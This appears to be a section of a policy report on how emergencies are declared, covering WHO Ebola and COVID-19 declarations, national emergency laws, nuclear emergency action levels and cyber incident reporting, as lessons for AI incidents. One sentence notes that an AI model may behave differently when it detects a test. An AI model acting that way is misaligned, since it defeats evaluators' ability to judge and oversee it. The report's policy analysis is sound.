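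The original statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test was negative and the WHO corrected the statement the same day. The declaration didn't depend on that case. Anyone who declares an emergency within two days will sometimes rely on a fact that later proves false, so it helps to have several independent grounds.

The Emergency Committee met on May 19, two days after the decision, and agreed with it, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Its agreement meant the timing made no practical difference, but whether Tedros should have waited for the committee is open to argument. One paragraph of Article 12 says that when the Director-General and the affected governments agree, he seeks the committee's views on recommendations. Another lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider before deciding that a PHEIC exists.

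A fast declaration didn't contain the outbreak. By November the outbreak had caused more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*, which also describes attacks on health workers, missing supplies and months of unpaid wages. The committee held its third meeting on November 17, and Tedros kept the PHEIC in force and revised his recommendations, according to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026). We can't tell from these figures how a later declaration would have changed the toll.

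### How national laws differ

An international declaration gives no official any new power inside a country. In its May 2026 recommendations, WHO asked the two affected governments to declare health emergencies under their own laws where appropriate. National laws vary widely in how much they demand of the declarer:

| Law | Declarer | Evidence or test | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | WHO Director-General | Extraordinary event, risk to other countries, possible need for a coordinated response | No fixed end; recommendations last three months unless extended | No outside body can overrule the decision |
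| US Public Health Service Act, section 319 | Health secretary | The Secretary's judgement, after any necessary consultation | 90 days, renewable | Notice to Congress within 48 hours |
| US Stafford Act | President, usually at a governor's request | Governor's finding that the event is beyond state and local capacity | No fixed end | Report to Congress if aid for one emergency exceeds $5 million |
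| US National Emergencies Act | President | No definition of an emergency | One year, renewable | Congress can vote to end it, but the President can veto the vote |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | An emergency, plus necessity and urgency | Regulations last up to 30 days; ministers can make new ones | Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them; courts can strike them down |

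None of these laws sets a deadline for deciding whether to declare an emergency. Their time limits apply only after a declaration, so they restrain officials who declare too readily but not those who wait too long.

Renewal under section 319, the law used to declare the American public health emergencies described earlier, can become routine. The Secretary declared a public health emergency over opioid addiction in October 2017, and later secretaries kept renewing it into 2025.

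A declaration under the Stafford Act normally begins with a request from a state's governor, who must activate the state's emergency plan and find that the event is too severe for state and local governments to handle without federal help. This provides evidence from officials close to the event, but it also lets a reluctant governor delay federal aid. The President can act without a request if the emergency falls mainly within federal responsibility, as President Trump did for COVID-19 in March 2020. The Act provides more aid for a "major disaster" than for an emergency, but a major disaster must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A computer failure that caused none of these events could qualify only as an emergency.

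The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define a national emergency. Congress wrote it to control presidential powers scattered through many other laws by setting procedures for their use. The President must publish the declaration, name the particular laws he intends to use, and renew the emergency each year. The oldest emergency still in effect, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote that the President couldn't veto. The Supreme Court ruled against that kind of vote in 1983, and Congress then changed the Act, so ending an emergency over the President's objection now requires a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

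Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is the most demanding of the five at the outset. It has no separate declaration; ministers make emergency regulations. To do so, they must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that new regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce its effects because existing law may be too weak or too slow, and that the need is urgent. The regulations must also be proportionate to the danger.

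Britain's Civil Contingencies Act defines an emergency broadly, to include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting communications, energy, money or health services. Ministers can act before the damage occurs. But no government has ever used the Act's emergency powers, so nobody knows how well its tests for using them work in practice. For COVID-19, ministers relied on an older public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, both of which gave them more time before Parliament had to review their decisions.

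### Broad discretion or firm limits?

The history of the International Health Regulations is a good argument for discretion. By the 1980s the old version covered only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, the Regulations didn't oblige the Chinese government to report it, because it wasn't on the list. The 2005 revision replaced the list with the questions in Annex 2 and a deliberately open definition of a PHEIC. Discretion also lets a declarer combine several weak signs, as Tedros did in May 2026, when no single figure would have justified the decision.

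However, open-ended definitions do little to restrain officials who want to use emergency powers. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, points out that many American states define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares one may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but their wording could already cover an AI incident. Cato favours setting stricter limits for AI emergencies in advance.

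When the pandemic began, Michigan had two emergency laws. One, from 1976, required the legislature's approval for an emergency to last more than 28 days. The other, from 1945, had no time limit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency in March 2020. The legislature extended it to April 30 and then refused to go further, so she continued under the 1945 law and also redeclared the emergency under the 1976 one. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court held unanimously that she couldn't restart the 28 days by herself. By four votes to three, it also struck down the 1945 law. The majority objected that the law handed over the legislature's own power by letting a governor take any "reasonable" and "necessary" measure for as long as the governor chose.

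Within days, however, Michigan's health department reimposed many of the restrictions under a separate public health law. Limiting one official's power to declare an emergency may just move the decision to another official with different powers. Anyone designing such a limit has to look at all the laws an official could use instead.

Pennsylvania's dispute was over who could end an emergency. Governor Tom Wolf could renew his own 90-day declarations. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that the resolution had to go to Wolf, who could veto it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's consent. The Cato Institute considers such reforms reactive and needlessly partisan because they came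 after governors had already used the powers. Lawmakers who set the limits before an emergency wouldn't know which party's governor they would be restraining.

Under a fixed limit of 21 days, the tenth extension follows the same rule as the first. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making extensions harder to obtain over time. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions of two months each would require 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80% for every one after that. In a legislature of 100 members, 21 could eventually end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to continue. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule with fewer steps, requiring a simple majority for the first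 extension and 60% for any later one.

Ackerman's scheme keeps the first decision fast and makes a permanent emergency hard to sustain. Its weakness is that some emergencies last for years. The American public health emergency over COVID-19 ran for more than three years, and under his scheme a determined minority could have ended it during a new wave of infections. Ackerman answers that a legislature facing a long-lasting problem has time to pass ordinary laws, but this is less convincing when the legislature cannot agree on them.

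The protection from requiring a larger majority at each successive vote also depends on what legislators know. If the executive controls the evidence, it can win each vote by describing the danger selectively. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency and require the government to show those committees its documents at once.

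## How do nuclear and cybersecurity operators declare their own emergencies?

The company that runs an American nuclear power plant also declares its emergencies. Like an AI developer, it holds most of the evidence and has a reason to wait. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, leaves it less room to delay by settling most of the decision years in advance. Companies also declare their own cybersecurity incidents, but mostly by criteria they write themselves, and the reporting period often starts only when the company reaches a conclusion about the incident.

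### Four classes of nuclear emergency

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* ranks emergencies in four classes by their potential or actual consequences and the response they need. The company chooses the class. The descriptions below combine the NRC's definitions for operators with those in the Arizona Emergency Information Network's public guide, *Emergency Action Level*.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Typical response |
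|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, but nobody expects a release of radiation that needs a response outside the site | Plant staff and outside agencies pay closer attention |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or may do so; any release should be well below the level at which the public needs protection | The company staffs its emergency centres as a precaution |
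| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Officials prepare to protect people nearby |
| General Emergency | Conditions threaten public safety | Officials probably tell people to shelter or leave |

A nuclear plant operator can declare any of the four emergency classes before radiation has hurt anyone. Plants also report many non-emergency events to the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The NRC keeps these reports separate from immediate notices of emergencies.

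Most nuclear emergency declarations are minor. In 2013, operators of the roughly 100 US reactors declared 29 Unusual Events (the lowest level), three Alerts and nothing more serious, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Declaring an Unusual Event causes little disruption, so plant staff and county officials get regular practice with the procedure. The WHO's system for declaring emergencies has no comparable low tier.

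### Agreeing on the readings beforehand

An emergency action level is a plant condition, fixed in advance, that requires the operator to declare a particular class of emergency. Under the NRC's emergency-planning rules, reproduced in full in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, a reactor's owner must agree on the levels with state and local governments and get the NRC's approval before the reactor starts up. The owner must then review the levels with those governments every year, and it can't replace the whole scheme without the NRC's approval. The parties therefore debate what a pressure reading means before any emergency, when nobody knows whom the answer will embarrass.

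Appendix E calls for action levels based on radiation monitors and on other readings, such as the pressure inside the containment building (the thick shell around the reactor) and the response of the emergency cooling system. Pressure can rise inside the building well before anything escapes from it, so an action level can trigger an emergency declaration before any harm occurs. The levels must also cover an armed attack on the plant.

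The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, publishes a method for writing the action levels. It starts with the class of emergency, describes an "initiating condition" in general terms, and then sets the action level that shows whether that condition exists. For a leak of cooling water, for example, the action level is a number of gallons per minute.

### From a reading to a declaration

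The shift manager, the senior licensed operator on duty, normally makes the first declaration. A more senior emergency director takes over the role later, but the shift manager doesn't need to ring head office for permission. Three time limits apply:

- The operator must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after the control room has indications that the plant has exceeded an action level.
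- The operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring.
- The operator must notify the NRC immediately after that, and no later than one hour after declaring.

State and local officials, not the company, decide whether to sound the sirens. The warning system is designed to reach people within about ten miles of the plant in about 15 minutes. If everyone used all the time available, people would hear the warning about 45 minutes after the reading, plus the time officials took to decide.

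Appendix E forbids operators to treat the first 15 minutes as a "grace period" for repairing the plant to avoid declaring an emergency. A crew that expects to close a valve in ten minutes would rather report a solved problem than an emergency. The crew may still close the valve first to protect the public, but must not delay the declaration so long that state and local officials lose the chance to act.

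Suppose instruments show at 2:00 a.m. that a reactor is losing 30 gallons of cooling water a minute from an unknown place. At many plants, an unidentified leak of more than 10 gallons a minute that lasts 15 minutes is an Unusual Event. The shift manager uses the 15 minutes to check the readings and declares an Unusual Event at 2:15. The plant must notify the state and the surrounding counties by 2:30.

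At 2:40 the leak grows, the pressure drops, and the emergency cooling system starts automatically. Three barriers separate the fuel from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The automatic start shows that the leak has breached the second barrier, which makes the event an Alert. The shift manager has until 2:55 to declare the Alert, but recognises the situation and declares it at 2:44. The plant must notify the state and counties by 2:59 and the NRC by 3:44.

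If temperatures above the core then show that the fuel tubes are failing too, the plant has lost two barriers and is in a Site Area Emergency. If the containment building is also in danger, the plant is in a General Emergency. The shift manager never has to wait for a radiation reading outside the plant or estimate how many people the accident might harm.

Each class also has an action level based on the emergency director's judgement. Engineers can't list every combination of failures, instruments can break, and several readings just below their limits may together be worse than one reading above its limit. The director can therefore declare an emergency when no single reading requires it, but can't ignore a reading that does. This is a mixed rule, like the one suggested for the town with the river gauge.

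### Three Mile Island

The NRC built most of this system after the accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop; the reactor shuts down automatically; a relief valve opens and sticks open, and cooling water escapes |
| 4:02 | Emergency cooling starts automatically; within minutes operators cut it back, because a misleading gauge suggests there is too much water |
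| 6:22 | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| About 6:55 | With radiation alarms sounding, the shift supervisor declares a site emergency |
| 7:02 | The plant notifies the state's emergency agency |
| 7:24 | The station manager declares a general emergency |
| 7:45 | The NRC's regional office learns of the accident |

At Three Mile Island, nearly three hours passed between the valve failure and the first emergency declaration. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped, and the average extra dose to people nearby was less than that from a chest X-ray.

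The operators didn't know they had an emergency, so they weren't hiding one. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took this to mean it had closed. Other instruments pointed to a leak, including a pressure gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water, but that gauge was on a panel behind the main controls. The plant's emergency plan called for declaring a site emergency when an event threatened an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to the immediate surroundings. The operators believed the valve was shut, so they had no reason to expect a release.

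Action levels based on conditions inside the plant address this directly. Today, the automatic start of emergency cooling during a leak would probably require an Alert soon after 4:02. The 15 minutes also start when the indications are available, whether or not the operators understand them, so an operator who misreads a panel can break the rule in good faith. Because the rule doesn't prevent such misreadings, the NRC also required changes to control rooms, training and staffing after the accident.

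The regulator was late because its regional office hadn't opened for the day, and the plant's first calls reached an answering service. Control rooms now have a dedicated line to an NRC operations centre that never closes, and plants must test their communications with it every month.

On March 30, 1979, two days into the Three Mile Island accident, NRC staff misinterpreted a radiation reading taken above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh first told people to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area. Plants must now plan for evacuation within about ten miles and give state and local officials estimates of how long it would take. A plant must update its estimate if local population growth would add 25% or 30 minutes to the evacuation time, whichever is less.

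The NRC treated the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency as guidance until it made the limit binding in *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), more than 30 years after the accident.

### Who declares a cyber incident?

A company under cyberattack has no equivalent of a regulator-approved action level. In its current guidance on incident response, issued in April 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, advises organisations to declare an incident when events meet criteria they have defined themselves. The declaration starts the response plan. Staff may apply the criteria to what they assume about an attack as well as to what they know, so they needn't wait for proof. NIST sets no numerical threshold or deadline, and private companies are mostly free to ignore the guidance.

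The federal government makes a separate judgement about whether an incident matters to the country. Under a presidential directive of 2016, federal agencies adopted a common scale:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, to the stability of the government or to American lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
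| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these |
| 2 | Medium | May have an impact on any of these |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an impact |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant". Agencies assign the level by judging the likely effects, and two analysts with the same facts could easily disagree about whether an impact will be "demonstrable" or "significant". The directive did not assign the decision to a single official. Committees of the National Security Council, or two or more of the agencies involved, could set up a group to coordinate the response. The attacked company supplies much of the evidence but has no say in the rating.

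Congress later gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to declare a significant cyber incident. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman attached the power to a competitiveness bill that passed the Senate, according to PubKGroup's *Peters & Portman Provision to Create Significant Incident Declaration for Major Cyber-Attacks*, and it became law in November 2021 as part of the infrastructure act. The Secretary may make a declaration if a significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and if other resources are probably insufficient. The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official, and can't delegate the decision. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and is renewable. It opens a response fund and puts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of coordinating the response, but it doesn't let the Secretary take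 over a company's network or order the company to disconnect it.

### DORA's numerical test

In its financial sector, the EU has come closer to the nuclear model. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and its supporting rules define "major" with numerical thresholds. Gomez and colleagues report that these include more than 10% of a service's users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above €100,000. In general, an incident counts as major only if it affects a critical service and meets at least two thresholds, although malicious access that could lead to data loss can count without meeting them.

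DORA also requires a firm to assess incidents as one if at least two occur within six months and have the same apparent root cause. Suppose a software fault stops a bank's payment service for an hour in France in January, in Spain in March and in Italy in May, and costs €40,000 each time. No single outage meets any of the thresholds above, but together they affect three countries and cost €120,000, so the bank must report a major incident.

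Gomez and colleagues included a similar step in their test for AI incidents, because a series of small failures may reveal a fault that no single failure would. The step depends on someone noticing that the failures share a cause. A bank can compare its own outages, but if the same AI model fails at 20 companies, each may see only one failure.

The duration and cost thresholds in DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for the financial sector, work well for outages, but a quiet data theft may reach neither. A bank knows how long its payment service was down and can usually count the clients affected, but it may not know for weeks what an intruder copied or whether the intruder is still in its systems.

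### When does the clock start?

A deadline of 72 hours may sound stricter than one of four days, but the starting point can matter more than the length.

| Rule | The clock starts when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, declaration | The control room has indications that the plant has exceeded an action level | 15 minutes |
| CIRCIA, ransom payments (not yet in force) | The company pays | 24 hours |
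| US defence contracts | The contractor discovers the incident | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, other incidents (not yet in force) | The company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| DORA, first report | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident, unless it classifies later |
| US securities rules | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days |

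Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA proposed detailed rules in 2024 and estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it for White House review on October 1. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on November 10. The duties don't apply until the final rule takes effect, which National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects in early 2027. The thresholds could still change, since CISA held meetings in June to hear more objections and suggestions, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes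 Ahead* (2026).

A company will almost certainly know when it has paid a ransom, so it has little control over when that clock starts. The moment of discovery is less clear, because an analyst may see an odd login without recognising a break-in. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, the company must also believe that the incident is "substantial". National Law Review describes this as a judgement that depends on the facts, such as serious effects on safety or a significant disruption of operations. A finding of materiality requires still more, because the company has to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important, which may involve estimating lost sales, repair costs and lawsuits.

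Suppose a listed electricity company sees a security alarm at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 2. By 3 p.m. its analysts reasonably believe that an intruder has disrupted operations. If CIRCIA were in force, the company would have to report to CISA by 3 p.m. on Thursday, March 5. The committee that judges materiality meets on March 9 and finds the incident material, so the company must tell investors by Friday, March 13. If the committee had met on March 23 instead, the company could have told investors as late as March 27, 25 days after the alarm, and still met the four-day deadline.

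The committee can gain those two weeks without lying, by asking for another estimate of the losses, waiting for outside investigators to finish their report, or leaving the question off its agenda. Analysts can similarly postpone a "reasonable belief", for example by recording the attack as a suspected technical fault until someone rules out a fault. Managers who would rather not know can set the internal criteria so high that few events reach the people whose conclusion starts the reporting clock.

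A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include deliberately postponing the committee meeting on materiality and relaxing internal deadlines during an incident. CISA has similarly tried to limit how long an organisation takes to form a belief that an incident has occurred. The standard allows experts to make a brief preliminary assessment, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, and CISA's 2024 proposal said this should take hours, not days. American health-privacy rules go further. They treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the day it would have known about it by exercising reasonable diligence, so the reporting period can begin before the organisation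 actually knows.

These protections mostly work afterwards, when a regulator can obtain emails and minutes. Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo did not tell investors until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. In 2018 the company that remained after the sale paid the SEC a $35 million penalty. The case predates the four-day rule, but it shows that a company can go nearly two years without reaching a conclusion about something its own staff already know.

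The SEC has reason to choose a later starting point and wait for a considered judgement, because investors may trade on a hasty report that turns out to be wrong. Officials containing an attack need information sooner and can accept that some of it will be wrong. CIRCIA and DORA therefore let companies report what they know and correct it later. An emergency rule that copied the SEC's starting point would give responders a well-considered report too late to act on it.

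### What nuclear power has and cybersecurity lacks

Self-declaration in nuclear power depends on agreed measurements as well as a short deadline. Operators, regulators and local officials all accept the measurements, which reflect physics that every reactor of the same type shares. Unlike a reactor, an intruder in a computer network may try to deceive the operator by deleting logs or imitating ordinary traffic. Networks can also differ so much that the same number of failed logins is normal at one company and alarming at another. Cybersecurity could borrow DORA's approach to outages more widely, but it probably can't have a complete set of action levels. AI systems present both problems, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and developers change their models often.

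The NRC can also see some of the evidence itself. Through an automatic link, the plant's computer sends it readings on the core and its cooling water, the containment building, radiation releases and the weather. The operator must switch on the link within an hour of declaring an Alert or anything more serious, so the NRC can use it to follow a declared emergency but not to discover one the operator has missed. CISA has no comparable link into private companies' networks.

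The NRC relies on its resident inspectors to notice emergencies that nobody declares. It began stationing inspectors at plants before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and expanded the programme afterwards, generally with at least two at each site. They can enter the control room, read the logs and question the staff. Inspectors don't declare emergencies for the company, but a shift manager who doesn't report an alarming reading knows that an inspector may see it the same morning.

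CISA couldn't station someone at each of 316,000 organisations. It also had almost 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to figures from a November hearing cited in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026), although the White House has since announced plans to hire more than 400 people. The number of organisations would be less of an obstacle in AI, because there are fewer developers of frontier models than there are nuclear sites in the United States.

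Nuclear operators also practise declaring emergencies. Every plant must exercise its own emergency plan every two years, and state and local authorities take part in exercises of the plans for the surrounding area on the same schedule. Over each eight-year cycle, the scenarios must vary and include an attack, an accident that escalates rapidly and an event with little or no release of radiation, so that staff don't learn to expect a disaster every time. If an exercise doesn't test the plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require another. The NRC has also long tracked, mostly in drills, how often operators classify events correctly and on time, and has increased inspections at plants that fall below 90%.

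Many companies hold cyber exercises too, and Mondaq recommends one to those preparing for CIRCIA. It suggests that outside lawyers direct the exercise, to help keep the discussion confidential. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether the company declares an emergency too late.

The NRC can fine an operator that fails to declare an emergency, and in a serious case can suspend its licence. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), CIRCIA will let CISA demand information from a company it suspects of failing to report, issue a subpoena and refer the matter for court action. These powers are better suited to obtaining a missing report than to punishing a late one. NIST does not penalise companies that ignore its advice on declaring incidents.

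It is uncertain how well the nuclear system would work in the worst case. No American plant has declared a General Emergency under the present classes, so the evidence for the highest class comes from exercises. The safeguards are also changing. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at American plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). In July, the NRC proposed letting every reactor operator choose "performance-based" emergency planning, which relies more on drill results and less on detailed requirements like those in Appendix E. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In a September 18 letter, the Senate Appropriations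 Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated how its reforms, taken together, would affect safety and independent oversight.

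## What does a late declaration cost?

The three-hour delay before the first declaration at Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant because the containment building held. But an epidemic keeps growing while officials wait. Reviewers have dated the main steps in several epidemics, so we can see where the delays occurred, but it's much harder to say how many people died because of them.

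### Where the time goes

A response to a new outbreak can lose time in four intervals: before anyone recognises the disease, before the WHO hears of it, before the Director-General declares a PHEIC, and before governments act on a large scale.

| Interval | Ebola, West Africa | Ebola, eastern Congo | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | 83 days (December 28, 2013 to March 21, 2014) | Two to three months (May to the end of July 2018) | At least two weeks (mid-December to December 30, 2019) |
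| Detection to notification | 2 days (to March 23) | About a day (to August 1) | 1 day (to December 31) |
| Notification to declaration | 138 days (to August 8) | 350 days (to July 17, 2019) | 30 days (to January 30, 2020) |
| Declaration to action | About six weeks | None, because the response began in August 2018 | About six weeks in most countries |

Some of these dates are debatable. The West African count starts with the death of the first known patient, which *The geography of waiting* (2026) puts on December 28, 2013. Detection means the day a laboratory in Lyon identified the virus, but Guinea's health ministry had sent an alert about an unidentified disease eight days earlier. For COVID-19, the WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31 from a Taiwanese enquiry, a disease-monitoring website and a public bulletin in Wuhan, not from a formal notification by the Chinese government.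 "Action" is the vaguest term, since some countries acted months before others.

No rule about declarations can shorten the first interval, because nobody yet knows there is anything to declare, but the length of that interval may matter a great deal. *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease is associated with longer and larger outbreaks* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) reviewed more than 40 years of Ebola outbreaks. The typical outbreak had about 60 cases and lasted about four months. Outbreaks that doctors recognised later tended to be longer and larger. Part of the reason may be that having few clinics in a district both delays recognition and makes Ebola harder to contain.

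### West Africa, 2014

At the end of March 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the West African Ebola outbreak unprecedented, while a WHO spokesman called it "relatively small", according to the magazine Limn. At a press conference in April the WHO also called the outbreak "unprecedented", but it didn't mobilise other countries. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on August 8. By then the three worst-affected countries and Nigeria had reported about 1,700 cases and 930 deaths.

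The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts appointed at the request of the WHO's Executive Board, called the delays in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable". Experienced WHO staff in Africa and at headquarters had sent warnings, but senior leaders either didn't receive them or didn't see how serious they were.

The panel attributed the delay partly to poor evidence. Families hid patients, reports of the spread were unreliable, and agencies used conflicting definitions of a case and wouldn't share their data. But the panel also found that WHO leaders were reluctant to challenge governments, worried about economic damage to the affected countries, and remembered the criticism for declaring a PHEIC over influenza in 2009. Better data would have done little to ease those concerns. The leaders also had no lesser formal alert to use instead.

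More than nine-tenths of the epidemic's roughly 28,600 reported cases came after the declaration. On September 19 the United Nations set up an emergency mission. The panel credits the mission with raising money and political support, but less with coordinating the work. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak already met the legal test for a PHEIC in March and that the five-month delay caused unnecessary deaths. It also blames the region's lack of health infrastructure, which an earlier declaration would not have quickly changed.

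In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski and colleagues (2015) used a model to estimate that the extra treatment beds introduced from September 2014 onwards prevented about 56,600 infections by early February 2015. They estimated that introducing the same beds a month earlier would have prevented a further 12,500. An earlier declaration would have prevented those 12,500 infections only if it had brought the beds sooner.

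### Eastern Congo, 2018–19

The longest wait in the table, for Ebola, probably did less harm. The Congolese government declared an outbreak on August 1, 2018, and vaccination began a week later. The WHO gave the outbreak its highest internal emergency grade, level 3, long before it declared a PHEIC, according to Rural 21's *Ebola outbreak declared as Public Health Emergency of International Concern*. That grade let it mobilise staff and supplies without an international declaration.

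The Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. By June 10 the outbreak had caused 2,071 cases and 1,396 deaths, according to *Rapid establishment of a frontline field laboratory*. In July a pastor who had travelled to Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, tested positive. The committee met again by teleconference on July 17, from noon until 4:30 p.m., according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). This time it recommended a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day.

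Aid organisations had wanted a declaration for months, partly to raise money. Tedros replied that he knew of no donor that had withheld funds for lack of one, according to Devex's *WHO declares global public health emergency in DRC Ebola outbreak*. But the committee complained that late funding had limited the response, especially preparations in neighbouring areas (CIDRAP's *WHO declares public health emergency over DRC Ebola*). A week after the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million more. The timing suggests the declaration helped, although the case in Goma had alarmed donors too.

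Besides money, the response faced obstacles that a declaration in Geneva couldn't remove. *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective* lists traditional burials, violent attacks on health workers and distrust of foreign treatments among the main reasons the disease kept spreading. Weekly cases peaked in April 2019, three months before the PHEIC was declared, and the outbreak ended in June 2020 after killing 2,287 people.

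### COVID-19 and the lost month

The WHO alerted all governments to the Wuhan cluster on January 5, 2020. Its Emergency Committee met on January 22 and 23 and split over whether to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Wuhan went into lockdown on the second day of the meeting, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the PHEIC a week later, on January 30, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

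*COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response that WHO member states had requested, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by January 22, eight days before the WHO declared one. The panel also argued that the WHO could have told governments earlier to assume that the virus spread between people, as respiratory viruses usually do, instead of waiting for proof. The WHO could have given that advice without declaring a PHEIC.

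The panel calls February "a lost month". The committee had said on January 30 that strong measures to find and isolate patients could still interrupt the spread, but only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures in February. Many did little until after March 11, when the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the Regulations at the time. By then, about 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries.

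The word "pandemic" may have frightened governments more than "public health emergency of international concern" had, but their hospitals were also starting to fill, so we can't tell how much the word itself achieved. Governments had already been warned by February, but they still applied a high threshold of their own before acting. The panel gives two reasons for their inaction that month. Governments didn't appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the consequences remained uncertain.

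The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early did much better than those that waited. Governments that acted early often had other advantages, such as experience of SARS and agencies set up to handle outbreaks, so speed can't explain all of the difference. Some organisations also acted before the PHEIC. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund for vaccine research, was supporting vaccine candidates by January 20, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. It could do this because it already had the money and the authority to spend it.

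### How much would earlier measures have saved?

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the epidemic across Chinese cities using data on the movements of mobile phones. They estimated how many fewer cases China would have had by the end of February if it had introduced the same travel restrictions, case isolation and social distancing sooner:

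| Measures start | Reduction in cases |
|---|---|
| One week earlier | 66% |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% |

The estimates assume that the measures would have worked equally well whenever they began. But locking down Wuhan three weeks earlier would have meant doing so on January 2, the day before Chinese officials told the WHO about 44 known patients. A government would have had to confine a city of 11 million people on that evidence, and the residents would have had to comply.

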